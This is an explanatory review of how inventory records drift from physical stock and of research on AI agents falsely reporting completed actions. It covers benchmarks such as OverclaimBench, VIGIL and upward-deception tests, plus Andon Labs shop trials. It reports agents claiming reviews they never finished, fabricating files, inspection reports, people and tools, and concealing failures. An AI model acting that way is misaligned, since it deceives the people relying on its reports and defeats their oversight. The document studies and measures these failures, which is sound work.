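# Detecting gaps between what an AI agent records and what physically happened

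## What inventory records and agent reports claim, and how errors in them are measured

An inventory record is the quantity of an item that a computer system lists as being in a store or warehouse, and physical stock is the quantity actually there. Companies keep a separate record for each SKU (stock keeping unit), which is one distinct product, so a four-pack and an eight-pack of the same battery have separate records. Reordering software, online shops and accountants all rely on the record because checking the shelf before every decision is impractical. The record often differs from the physical stock, and researchers call any such difference inventory record inaccuracy.

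AI agents can add more errors to inventory records. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a purchasing system, an email account or a robot arm. In each use of a tool, known as a tool call, the agent sends a structured request and the tool returns a response. An agent that manages stock can also change the inventory record, and it can record events that never took place.

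Suppose a small store keeps all its goods on the shelves and leaves restocking to an agent. The inventory record shows 10 packs of batteries, and the shelf holds 10. The agent books a worker to bring 50 packs from a warehouse, gets a confirmation, records 50 packs as received and tells the manager that it has restocked 50 packs. The record now shows 60 packs, but the worker never came and the shelf still holds 10.

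### Statement, log, database and shelf

The agent's statement to the manager, the log of its tool calls, the inventory database, and the stock on the shelf can all differ.

Sometimes the database alone shows that an agent's statement is false. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database contains no refund. Advani calls this "false success." The broader term "false completion report" covers any statement or log entry in which an agent says an action was done when it was not.

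An agent may report events that never happened. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an experiment from spring 2025, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, now an old model, managed a small office shop. It could restock the shop only by asking people at Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, to do the physical work. The agent described discussing restocking plans with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. It then claimed to have visited the Simpsons' home address in person to sign a contract.

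The log can also disagree with the database. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) describe a tool call by four things: the action *a*, the response *r*, the state of the world *S* before the action and the state *S′* after it. A call is atomic if *r* accurately reflects the change from *S* to *S′*. Agent software usually assumes that every call is atomic, but this is often false in real systems. A purchasing system might return a success code after booking only 30 of the 50 packs. Or the connection could time out after the server has accepted the order, so the agent receives an error message but the packs still arrive. The second case produces an unrecorded action, one that took place but is missing from the agent's report. If the agent treats the order as failed and places it again, 100 packs will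 arrive.

Their remedy is a postcondition check, which tests after an action whether the state it should have produced now holds. The test has to be complete. For an invoice, it must confirm the invoice number and the amount, because a test that looked only for the row's existence would pass a half-finished entry. Such checks catch many errors, but in their experiments the checks read the state of software. In the battery example, a check that the record equals 60 would pass even though the shelf does not hold 60 packs, and no query to the inventory database can test the shelf count.

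The agent's statement, its log and the inventory database can all agree that 50 packs are on the shelf when they aren't. Suppose the worker who was due to deliver them stays at home. If nothing at the shelf feeds into the software, all three records will be the same as if the packs had been delivered, so reading them can't show whether the delivery happened. They are effectively one piece of evidence, because the agent's own calls produced the log entries and the new inventory record, and its statement repeats them. Scanning each pack's barcode as it reached the shelf would distinguish the two cases, because the log would then contain evidence from the shelf.

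An agent's own final check can also lack independence. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs by agents on digital tasks. In the 35 runs that ended with a final report, the agent always stated that it had verified every specified requirement. The agents could not see the grader's criterion, so each had to devise its own, and the evidence for the final check came from the agent itself. In three of the runs, the agent noticed a discrepancy but attributed it to something outside its own work, such as a defect in its test code.

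An agent's records can still differ from what physically happened when its calls control a robot directly. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had agents operate robot arms and scored the physical outcome separately from the agents' claims. In one run on a real robot, a program written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, placed three dominoes without checking the spacing between them, and the agent wrongly declared the task complete. Bai and colleagues also point out that every action can succeed while the task fails. A robot might correctly log 50 successful grasps and 50 successful releases but leave the batteries in the wrong aisle.

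### How a record changes without a look at the shelf

The gap between database and shelf is much older than AI agents, and it follows from the way stores keep their records. Kang and Gershwin (2004), in *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems*, write the usual update rule as an equation, here in words:

new record = old record + recorded receipts − recorded sales

The figure for receipts comes from order records or delivery checks, and the figure for sales from barcode scans at the checkout. The trade calls the result perpetual inventory. Every term on the right is a record of an event, and none is an observation of the shelf. The physical stock follows an equation of its own:

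new stock = old stock + real receipts − real sales − unrecorded losses

Unrecorded losses include undetected theft, for example. Now define the record error as physical stock minus inventory record, so that a negative error means the record overstates the stock. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives:

new error = old error + (real receipts − recorded receipts) − (real sales − recorded sales) − unrecorded losses

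Kang and Gershwin assume in their model that receipts and sales are correctly known, and they study the losses. A false restock, by contrast, is an error in the receipts. For the batteries, recorded receipts are 50 and real receipts are 0, so the error changes from 0 to −50.

Correct transactions leave an existing error unchanged. If the store sells four packs the next day and scans them all properly, the record falls to 56 and the shelf to 6, so the error is still −50. The error disappears only if an opposite error happens to offset it or if someone reconciles the record, which means comparing it with independent evidence of the real state and correcting the difference. Kang and Gershwin note that stores commonly do this at least once a year, by counting everything for their financial reports.

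### Measuring the error

Glock, Syntetos and Rekik (2025), in *On the measurement of inventory record inaccuracies*, found a wide variety of measures for errors in inventory records and little consensus about which are acceptable. They reviewed 37 academic papers, interviewed 25 retail executives and discussed the results with 46 retail professionals in a workshop.

The measures can give very different results for the same stock. In the table below, the record for batteries includes the false restock. The shampoo record has the opposite error, because 50 bottles arrived but the agent's call timed out and nobody entered them. The records for beans and soap have small, ordinary errors.

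| Item | Inventory record | Physical stock | Record error | Absolute error, % of record | Absolute error, % of physical stock |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Batteries | 60 | 10 | −50 | 83% | 500% |
| Shampoo | 30 | 80 | +50 | 167% | 63% |
| Canned beans | 200 | 198 | −2 | 1% | 1% |
| Soap | 40 | 42 | +2 | 5% | 5% |
| Razor blades | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Total, or mean for percentages | 342 | 342 | 0 | 51% | 114% |

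One measure counts each record as **right or wrong**. Four of the five records are wrong, so the inaccuracy is 80%. This percentage is easy to understand and to compare between stores, but it counts the two missing cans of beans as much as the 50 missing packs of batteries.

A record can also be counted as right if its error is within a tolerance. If errors of up to five units are acceptable, only the batteries and the shampoo are wrong, and the inaccuracy falls to 40%. At one large retailer described by Kang and Gershwin, average accuracy rose from 51% to 76% with a five-unit tolerance. A tolerance can also be a percentage, usually of the recorded quantity, but Glock and colleagues argue that it should be a percentage of the physical stock. Because of the false restock, the record shows 60 packs of batteries when the shelf holds 10, so a 10% tolerance allows an error of six packs if it is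 based on the record and one pack if it is based on the physical stock.

**Signed error.** The errors of the five items add up to zero, although four records are wrong and two are badly wrong. Accountants can still use the total, particularly when it is expressed in money, to check whether the stock as a whole is worth what the books show. One executive told Glock and colleagues that offsetting surpluses and shortages are acceptable for financial purposes, but that replenishment requires figures for each article in each branch.

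**Absolute error** is the sum of the errors with their signs dropped, here 50 + 50 + 2 + 2 = 104 units. Nothing cancels, but the total doesn't show how much stock is missing and how much is extra. It also depends on how many units a department handles, so one that sells cans by the hundred will tend to look worse than one that sells a few expensive drills.

**Percentage error.** Dividing each absolute error by the size of the stock removes the problem of scale, but the result depends on whether the divisor is the recorded or the physical stock. The average error is 51% with the recorded stock and 114% with the physical stock. Glock and colleagues favor the physical stock because they think an error should be relative to what is there, not to what the system shows. They also note that dividing by the record penalizes positive errors, where the record understates the stock, more heavily. The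 error for an overstated record cannot exceed 100%, because physical stock cannot be negative, but the error for an understated record has no upper limit. The same 50-unit error is therefore 83% for the batteries and 167% for the shampoo.

Dividing by physical stock fails in the worst case, when the shelf is empty but the record shows stock. Once the store sells its last 10 packs of batteries, the record shows 50 and the calculation would divide by zero. One of the reviewed papers, by Kull and colleagues (2013), set the error to zero in such cases, which gives an empty shelf with 50 nonexistent packs the same score as a perfect record. For zero divisors in the record-based version, Glock and colleagues suggest taking the difference between total physical stock and total recorded stock and dividing it by the recorded total. This avoids the division by zero but lets errors cancel out again.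 Both totals in the table are 342, so the result is 0%.

### Why the direction of an error matters

The 37 papers contain 47 uses of error measures. Glock and colleagues count 26 that only classify records as right or wrong, with or without a tolerance, and just 9 that show the direction of the error.

For actions that never occurred, that is a serious omission. The batteries and the shampoo look the same in a right-or-wrong measure, and each contributes 50 units to the absolute error. But the store needs to bring in batteries and hold off on shampoo. An overstated record leads to empty shelves, because the ordering software counts on stock that does not exist, and an understated record leads to excess stock. A false report of a restock always pushes the error in the negative direction. (A false report that the agent removed expired goods pushes it in the positive direction, since the goods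 are still there.)

The direction and size of an error together also help identify its cause. Correctly recorded sales leave the error unchanged, so a shortage of exactly 50 packs on an item with a logged receipt of 50 is a good reason to check that receipt. It is not proof, because theft also produces negative errors. Retailers often report negative errors as shrink, or lost stock, usually as a percentage of sales. Here, that would mean recording the loss of 50 packs of batteries that the store never received, and the store might investigate a theft that didn't happen.

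Glock and colleagues recommend using at least two measures together, such as the share of accurate records and the average percentage error. That pair would not show whether records are too high or too low. For replenishment, they recommend the signed error of each SKU, which also suits an agent's claims about restocking.

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated houses and gave each run two scores. *W* is 1 if the world ends in the required state, and *B* is 1 if the agent also reports that state correctly. The difference *W* − *B* is 1 when an agent turns on a lamp as required but never reports it, which is roughly an unrecorded action. If the agent never touches the lamp but reports success, both scores are 0, so the difference is 0, the same as for an agent that completes the task and reports it correctly. Chen and colleagues therefore count false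 reports separately.

Rates of false completion reports also depend on the divisor. Suppose an agent attempts 100 restocks and completes 80, but reports success for those 80 and for 15 of the 20 that failed. Then 15 of its 95 success claims are false, or about 16%, while 15 of its 20 failures were reported as successes, or 75%. Bai and colleagues report both rates, while Advani reports false success as a share of failures. A manager deciding whether to believe a message that the batteries are on the shelf needs the share of claims that are false. The share of failures reported as successes shows how often someone relying on the agent's reports would miss a failed restock.

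## How inventory records drift from the stock, and how often

Kang and Gershwin divide the causes of inaccurate inventory records into lost stock, transaction errors, misplaced goods and misidentified goods. Errors add up if they are always in the same direction, but partly cancel if some make the record too high and others make it too low.

### Causes, and the direction of each error

Undetected loss always makes the record too high. Shoppers and employees steal, suppliers' staff steal while restocking their own products, people eat goods in the aisles, and some stock spoils or breaks. The record stays correct if someone notices the loss and enters it. If an employee throws out 10 expired yogurts and nobody writes them off, the record is 10 too high, an error of −10.

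Kang and Gershwin cite a 2001 survey of 200 European companies in which retailers lost stock worth 1.75% of sales a year. The retailers did not know where or how 59% of it had gone, which is about 1% of sales. Losses vary by product. One supermarket chain lost 1.14% of sales overall but 8% for batteries and 5% for razor blades, which are small, expensive and easy to steal.

Kang and Gershwin describe a test of how quickly such errors build up at a global retailer they call Company A. Observers followed one manufacturer's best-selling product in dozens of North American stores. They set each record equal to the physical stock, then counted the product weekly. After eight weeks, the stock was below the record by an average of 5% of the quantity sold, or about 20 units for a store that had sold 400.

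Receiving errors can be negative or positive. If the delivery note lists 50 packs and the clerk doesn't notice that the box holds 45, the error is −5. If the box holds 55, the error is +5.

Checkout errors often come in pairs. Stores typically reward cashiers for speed, and a cashier with two similar products at the same price may scan one of them twice instead of scanning each. Suppose a customer buys a can of chicken soup and a can of beef soup, and the cashier scans the chicken soup twice. The inventory record for chicken soup is then one can too low and the record for beef soup is one can too high, although the combined total is correct.

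Wrong labels can cause the same kind of error in a whole batch. If a supplier puts beef labels on 24 cans of chicken soup, the scan at delivery adds them to the beef record, so beef has an error of −24 and chicken an error of +24. These errors shrink if the checkout scans the same wrong labels, but remain if an employee relabels the cans without correcting the records.

Misplaced goods are a less clear case. If a shopper leaves a jar of honey among the shampoo, the store still holds the same number of jars, so strictly the record is right. But other customers won't find the jar, and Kang and Gershwin point out that for revenue it might as well not exist. The record is then one higher than the stock customers can buy. If a count misses the jar, the store lowers the record, which will be one too low when the jar turns up.

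Corrections can also introduce errors. An employee may miscount a shelf and replace a correct number with one that is too high or too low. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) cites an early study by Rinehart (1960) that traced around 80% of discrepancies to the correction procedures, though this is a single, old result.

Errors that all go in one direction make a record much less accurate than equally frequent errors that go in both. Suppose a store sells 3,600 units of a product between counts. If thieves take one unit for every 100 sold, the record ends up 36 units too high. If cashiers instead make a one-unit mistake on one sale in 100, up or down at random, there are also 36 errors, but most of them cancel out. The typical net error is the square root of 36, or 6 units.

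*Inventory Record Inaccuracy: Causes and Labor Effects* (Chuang and Oliva, 2015) found the same pattern in a simulated store with a shelf and a backroom. The simulation covered 243 combinations of five kinds of error over 360 days. Unrecorded loss never exceeded 2% of the goods flowing through each location, while checkout and data-entry errors could reach 10% in either direction. Loss still accounted for 98% of the variation in record error, partly because the model assumes that checkout and data-entry errors average zero. The model also assumes that the store records every delivery correctly, so it includes nothing like a false restock.

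### How many records are wrong in stores

On average, 51% of Company A's records matched the stock exactly, but the share was between 70% and 75% in the best store and only a third in another. About one product in four, on average, was off by six units or more.

DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were inaccurate. Rekik and colleagues report that the average gap was five units, or 35% of the average quantity on the shelf. Kang and Gershwin, who appear to describe the same data, report that 20% of the records were off by six units or more. So this retailer had a larger share of wrong records than Company A, but a slightly smaller share that were off by six units or more.

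Neither result shows how many records were too high and how many too low. Rekik and colleagues report both for a large British grocery chain. They analyzed about 140,000 records from 11 stores, covering some 24,000 products. The stores ranged from small city-center shops to large supermarkets, and a contractor had counted each one between 91 and 244 days after the previous count. The counts showed that:

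| State of the record | Share of records | Average size of the error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact | 35.3% | 0 |
| Overstated (negative error) | 39.4% | 5.9 units |
| Understated (positive error) | 25.3% | 6.6 units |

About 90% of records were within 10 units of the actual stock, but errors ranged from −873 to +1,384 units. The average signed error was only −0.66 units because surpluses and shortages largely canceled out. More records were too high than too low, which is what undetected loss would produce. Theft can't explain the quarter of records that were too low, so errors in receiving, scanning, labeling or correction must be common too.

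RGIS's *ECR Inventory Accuracy Research Study* reports that a study of seven European retailers found errors in around 60% of records. RGIS sells stock-counting services, so it benefits from a high figure, but 60% is close to the results of the two academic studies.

These rates describe records at the time of a count, often months after the previous one. If the previous count was accurate, a smaller share of records would have been wrong in the weeks after it. The rates therefore overstate how often a record is wrong on a randomly chosen day, though none of the three studies shows by how much.

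### Which records go wrong

DeHoratius and Raman found that differences between product categories account for 26.4% of the variation in record error, differences between stores for 2.7%, and differences between individual products within a category for about 71%. At this retailer, then, knowing which store a record came from barely helped predict how wrong it was likely to be, and knowing the category helped only somewhat.

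The study also found that products that sold more had larger errors, while expensive products and those the retailer counted more often had smaller ones. Errors were also larger in stores that were more densely stocked or carried a wider range of products.

Rekik and colleagues used regression to estimate how the absolute error varies with each of several further factors when the others are held equal. The error was about 0.52% larger for a product with 1% more average stock, 0.06% larger for one with 1% more restocks, and 0.04% larger for one with 1% more units sold. By these estimates, a product with twice the stock has errors more than 40% larger, while one with twice the sales has errors about 3% larger. Perishable products had errors about 6% larger than other products.

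They attribute the errors to the amount of handling. Each restock requires someone to check a delivery, carry goods from the backroom and put them in the right place, and any of these steps can go wrong. More stock means more cases to open and more units to misplace. With perishables, employees must also move older goods to the front, check dates, mark down prices and remove what has expired. Sales volume has little effect once the analysis accounts for stock and restocking, which suggests that it was partly a stand-in for handling in earlier work.

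When Rekik and colleagues repeated the analysis with the error as a percentage of physical stock, products with more stock, more restocks or a short shelf life still had larger errors. The percentage adjusts for stock size, since a larger stock leaves room for a larger error however it is handled (a store can't lose 50 packs from a stock of 10).

Although promotions bring more sales and restocking, products with more days on promotion had slightly smaller errors in their inventory records, other things equal. The effect was not statistically significant when errors were expressed as percentages. Rekik and colleagues attribute the smaller errors to the checks that come with a promotion, since employees verify price tags, displays and stock, and suppliers want auditable sales figures before they reimburse a discount. If they are right, handling stock can make its record more accurate when it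 includes checking the goods.

The study cannot show how errors grow with time, because all the products in a store had gone the same number of days since the last count, so the effect of time can't be separated from other differences between the stores. The estimate for that interval is negative, which taken literally would mean that records become more accurate the longer they go without a count. The whole model accounts for about 27% of the variation in error size.

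Individual errors can be very rare and still spoil most records. The average product in the grocery study sold 1.9 units a day and had about 20 restocks between counts, which were on average about 150 days apart. Counting each unit sold and each restock as one event gives roughly 300 events. Suppose each event has the same independent chance *p* of making the record wrong, and no later error cancels an earlier one. Then:

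share of records still right = (1 − *p*)^300

Setting this share to the observed 35% gives a *p* of about 0.35%, or one error in just under 300 events. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because products differ widely and theft can happen without a recorded event. Still, a store could handle 99.6% of events correctly and find almost two thirds of its records wrong at the next count.

### Staffing

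Who handles the stock also matters. Chuang and Oliva followed five stores of a global DIY chain for 10 months. Each store had 13 sections, whose managers decided how many hours their staff worked and how many products to check. The staff logged only the 66,525 records they found to be wrong, so the study measures how large the errors were, not what share of records had one. Because some sections had few corrections in a month, Chuang and Oliva steadied those monthly averages with a statistical model that drew on the section's other months.

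An extra 100 full-time labor hours in a section in a month was associated with an estimated 4% smaller average error. Sections averaged about 1,070 hours a month across all kinds of labor. More customer transactions were associated with larger errors, which fits the pattern of errors growing as stock is handled more.

Part-time labor did not reduce errors. In the simplest analysis, more part-time hours were associated with larger errors, but that effect became indistinguishable from zero once the analysis included stock density and the number of transactions. Store managers told the researchers that part-timers were less well trained and more likely to take the wrong product from the backroom or shelve products in the wrong place. They also brought in part-timers mainly in busy seasons, so months with more part-time hours may have had larger errors because there was more work to do. The researchers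 estimated the split between full-time and part-time hours from each store's headcount, assuming that a part-timer works half as much as a full-timer.

### Warehouses and distribution centers

Some records are wrong before a store opens. Chuang and Oliva cite a study by Raman and colleagues (2001) that found incorrect records for 29% of the items in a store that had not yet opened. Barratt, Rabinovich and Sodero (2010), in *Inventory Accuracy* (Supply Chain Management Review), give a figure of 25% for a new store of a large electronics retailer and say the errors probably came from its distribution center.

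Records also drift in distribution centers, where there are no shoppers to steal, move or mix up the goods. In *Investigating the Effects of Daily Inventory Record Inaccuracy in Multichannel Retailing*, Kull, Barratt and colleagues (2013) counted 27 products in a US clothing retailer's distribution center on 10 consecutive working days. The center kept separate stock for shops and for online orders, which gave 54 sets of stock and 540 counts. The researchers counted before work began each morning, and employees did not know which products were being counted. The company had audited the whole center two weeks earlier.

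The gap between record and stock changed on about 61% of the days when goods came in or went out. On days without such transactions, it changed 39% of the time for the online stock and 23% of the time for the shop stock. Transactions therefore seem to raise the chance of an error, but many errors occur without a recorded event, for example when employees move goods inside the building or when goods break or disappear.

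Barratt and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the later paper, describe what is apparently the same count. The record was wrong 58.1% of the time for the online stock and 30.7% of the time for the shop stock, but the average gap was 3 units for the online stock and 31 units for the shop stock. They say errors are more frequent in the online stock because customers place many small orders, each a chance for an error, and larger in the shop stock because shops place a few large orders.

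Some of these errors were brief. In five of the 54 series, the average and spread that Kull and colleagues published are consistent with a record that was correct on nine days and showed zero on the tenth, when the goods were still in stock. Entering a stock movement late could produce that pattern, although Barratt and colleagues say that delays and transactions did not account for the errors as a whole.

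Unlike store records, the records in the clothing center were on average slightly too low, by 2.3% of the stock for online orders and 0.7% for the shops. Kull and colleagues suggest that this is because workers sent to collect an order notice when goods are missing, and the center then corrects the overstated record. Workers have no similar way to notice when a record is too low.

In a pilot study at a pet retailer's distribution center, Barratt and colleagues counted 30 products for seven days and again found that records tended to understate the stock. Fast-moving products, such as canned pet food, had no errors, while errors for the 20 slower or bulkier products varied widely. Kull and colleagues found that sales speed had no significant effect on the average error or its daily variation. Both samples are small, but they suggest that the number of transactions may not fully explain the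 errors.

### Agents that record many events a day

None of these studies measured an AI agent, so the estimates here are inferred from people's errors. If each recorded event has some chance of being wrong, an agent that records more events will make a record wrong sooner. In the calculation for the grocery chain, a product has about two events a day and takes 150 days to reach 300. An agent that recorded 20 events a day for the same product, with the same error rate, would reach 300 in 15 days, and about 65% of such records would then be wrong. To keep the record as accurate over 150 days as it is now, the agent would need about a tenth of the current error rate.

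This section counts only entries that stand for a physical event. An agent that books ten deliveries makes ten separate claims about what reached the shelf. Splitting one delivery into ten log entries gives the agent more entries to get wrong, but does not mean it handled the goods ten times.

False restocks also always push the record too high, as theft does. Ten false restocks of 50 packs would leave the record 500 packs too high, whereas ten miscounts of 50 packs, up or down at random, would typically leave it about 160 packs off. An agent's errors might be less independent than a cashier's. If it misreads one supplier's confirmation message as proof of delivery, it could repeat the mistake for every product from that supplier.

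The result for promotions suggests that more events don't necessarily lead to more error if some of them include a check of the goods. For example, a worker can photograph or scan the shelf during a restock, and the photo or scan can be used to correct the record.

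## How often AI agents report actions that did not happen

The error rates in the previous section come from people. Researchers have also measured false reports by AI agents directly, mostly on software tasks, where a transcript of every tool call shows what the agent did. Fewer tests cover agents that move objects, and the evidence from real shops is anecdotal.

### Reviews that agents did not finish

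Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents sets of files to review and checked which ones each agent had read. Their test, OverclaimBench, contains five jobs, including turning a software team's backlog into a plan, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs and deciding whether a payments service is ready to ship. Every job was feasible, since the tools worked and its files all fitted into each model's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The researchers also asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

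The researchers ran 12 models 20 times on each job, except for three jobs that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs. They counted a file as touched if the agent had seen at least one line unique to that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs.

Another model then compared each agent's final response with the list of untouched files. It classified the responses by whether the agent admitted the gap, did not mention it, or claimed to have reviewed everything. The table gives the results for six of the models and for all 12 together.

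| Model | Runs with a file untouched | Of these: admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| All 12 models | 68% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

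Smyth and colleagues classify 80.4% of incomplete reviews as misleading, counting both false claims of completion and failures to mention the skipped files. Only the false claims, 52.8%, are false completion reports. The distinction matters most for Grok-4.6, which seldom claimed a complete review but usually didn't mention the gap. Checking only its explicit claims would reveal few errors and miss most of the skipped files.

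In OverclaimBench, 409 runs ended with a false claim of a complete review. Only 366 runs touched every file, so at most 366 could have ended with a true one. At least about 53% of the claims of a complete review were therefore false (409 of at most 775).

The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each job. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The misses came mainly from the skipped lines, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but anyone who read the admission would know that the files needed another look.

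Letting an agent delegate parts of a job to helper agents, called subagents, did not make its reports more reliable. In 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Runs with subagents were more likely to touch every file. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the final response failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. An agent that runs a store is in a similar position, since it delegates nearly all physical work and then reports on it.

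These rates are for long, tedious reviews. The researchers used large sets of files partly because agents did not reliably overclaim on simpler ones, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. They warn against applying the rates to all agent work.

### Tasks that could not succeed

Agents could have finished every job in OverclaimBench. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead studied what agents report when they can't finish. They wrote 200 tasks that involve reading, searching, downloading and writing, each with an obstacle such as a broken tool or a missing file. They use the term "agentic upward deception" for when an agent conceals its failure and reports or acts as if the task had succeeded, as a subordinate might do with a superior.

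They tested 11 models, most of them from 2025. These are the average results:

| Obstacle | What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---:|
| The tool for reading files fails | Answered without reporting the failure | 63% |
| The file lacks the needed information | Answered as if the file supported the answer | 76% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is available | Used the other file without saying so | 54% |
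| The agent has no download tool | Did not report the failure | 72% |
| | Fabricated the file | 22% |
| The document does not exist online | Did not report the failure | about 60% |
| | Fabricated the file | 45% |

The missing download tool is the closest match to a failed restock, because the agent has no way to do what the user wants. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), the earlier full version of the study, includes case studies of agents that could not download a file. The agents made up whole medical records or policy reports, saved them under the file names the user had requested and analyzed them as if they were the originals. A postcondition check that looked only for the right file name would have passed.

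A model that reports one kind of obstacle may not report another. GPT-5 always reported the problem when the document did not exist online, but it failed to report a missing download tool in 72.5% of runs. A store that tested its agent on canceled orders would therefore learn little about how the agent reports a delivery that never came.

When a task demanded a fixed format, three models concealed the failure in 88% to 95% of runs, compared with 48% to 73% without that demand. Many inventory systems have a field for the quantity received but no obvious place to record that the quantity is unknown, so they might also make agents more likely to conceal failures.

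Guo and colleagues tested two ways to reduce concealment. An explicit instruction to be honest lowered the concealment rates of three models from 64–83% to 25–50%. A special tool for reporting failures lowered the rate from 92.5% to 25% when the reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the agent had no download tool.

Agents also falsely report success when researchers have not inserted obstacles. Advani, for example, found this on the existing benchmarks tau2-bench and AppWorld, which test customer service and the use of everyday apps.

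### Agents in simulated houses

VIGIL, a test that Chen and colleagues ran in simulated houses, is closer to physical work because the agent has to find objects, approach them and change their state. At each step the agent sees one first-person image. The simulator never indicates whether an action worked. If it did, an agent could pass by repeating the confirmation without judging anything itself. Each run should end with a report that gives a status, such as success, fail, open or off, which a program compares with the true state of the simulated house.

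Chen and colleagues ran 20 models on 1,000 household tasks, ranging from clicking on a visible object to moving several objects in sequence. Two of the models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, left the house in the required state about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of tasks. When the model's report also had to be correct, their scores fell to 37.1% and 17.4%.

Most of that difference comes from unrecorded actions. InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state in 399 tasks but correctly reported only 174 of them. In 201 of the other 225, it ran out of steps without reporting anything, and after reaching the goal it mostly kept navigating around the house.

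Among the other models, Claude Sonnet 4 made a false report in 69.9% of tasks, GPT-5.4 in 54.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.6% and Qwen3.6-27B in 18.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 completed and correctly reported only 21.1% of tasks. Some of the false reports are errors of observation, because in one of the eight kinds of task the agent only has to look at an object and report its state. The models are no longer current (Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025), and newer ones may do better.

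The researchers also measured how much progress agents had made when they falsely reported success. For each of the 10 models they examined in detail, 65% to 88% of these reports came when the agent had neither moved closer to the object nor changed anything relevant. Near misses were rare. The agent may have misjudged what it saw or used the report to end the run, and Chen and colleagues say they can't determine which from their test. If restocking agents behaved the same way, a false restocking report would usually mean that none of the 50 packs had arrived, rather than 45 of them.

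In another experiment, the agent received feedback from the simulator after each action on whether its path was blocked and whether an object was out of reach, as a real robot might from its sensors. With this feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of tasks completed rose by 13.9 percentage points, and its share both completed and correctly reported rose by 13.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but it ran out of steps without making a report more often, and its share of tasks both completed and correctly reported rose by only 0.9 points.

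### Shops, vending machines and a café

Andon Labs, which supplied the physical labor for Project Vend, has also put agents in charge of other small businesses, and people handle the goods there too. Attendants restock the shelves at Andon Market in San Francisco (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026), and baristas make the coffee at a café in Stockholm (Associated Press, *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*, 2026). The agents order goods and manage the staff, so they can only learn what is on the shelves through messages, cameras or their own notes.

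The operators have described many errors by these agents, but only some were false reports that a task was done. The clearest example is in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. A staff member asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI, for the latest monthly safety inspection document. No such document existed. The agent made up an inspection date, a list of findings and a repair to the cabinet hinges, and said it had emailed the PDF. Before replying, it wrote in its reasoning, "But we cannot send email. But we can say we did."

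Another vending machine agent, running on GPT-5, told staff that it prepared purchases by filling an Amazon cart and stopping before the final click. It had no tool for this. When an employee asked for details, it invented a tool name and a list of inputs. After being told that it might be shut down for lying, it offered to stop preparing carts but did not admit that it had never prepared any.

The conversation about restocking with the nonexistent Sarah in Project Vend was also a false report. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic tasked an AI with running a vending machine in its offices*, the same agent later invented a meeting with Anthropic's security staff. It also said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. The agent could not have kept that promise, but it would have made a false completion report only if it had logged the deliveries as made.

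Andon Labs says that its agents give customers false information "from time to time", for instance about the status of special orders, and that most of it is unintentional. The correct information may no longer fit in the agent's context window, or the agent may not have used the tool that would have verified its claim.

Forgetting seems to have caused many of the problems at the Stockholm café. Its agent, Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, missed deadlines with the main wholesaler five times in about two weeks and had to place expensive emergency orders, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. On some days it failed to order bread in time and the baristas took sandwiches off the menu, as Landymore reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). Neither account mentions a claim that the missing goods had arrived.

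Forgetting orders can also lead an agent to overstock. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a café with a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that the limited context window might be the cause, because the agent forgets old orders that no longer fit in it. Mona also placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which may have the same cause, though poor planning could also explain it. To the agent, a forgotten order is much like an unrecorded action, and it leads to the same mistake as an inventory record that is too low, even if the café's database lists all the stock.

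An agent can lose track of information that is still stored in its memory. Stan reported in *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) that the agent at Andon Market, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. When Andon Labs told the agent to search its memory for the rules, it found them and recommended dismissing the employee.

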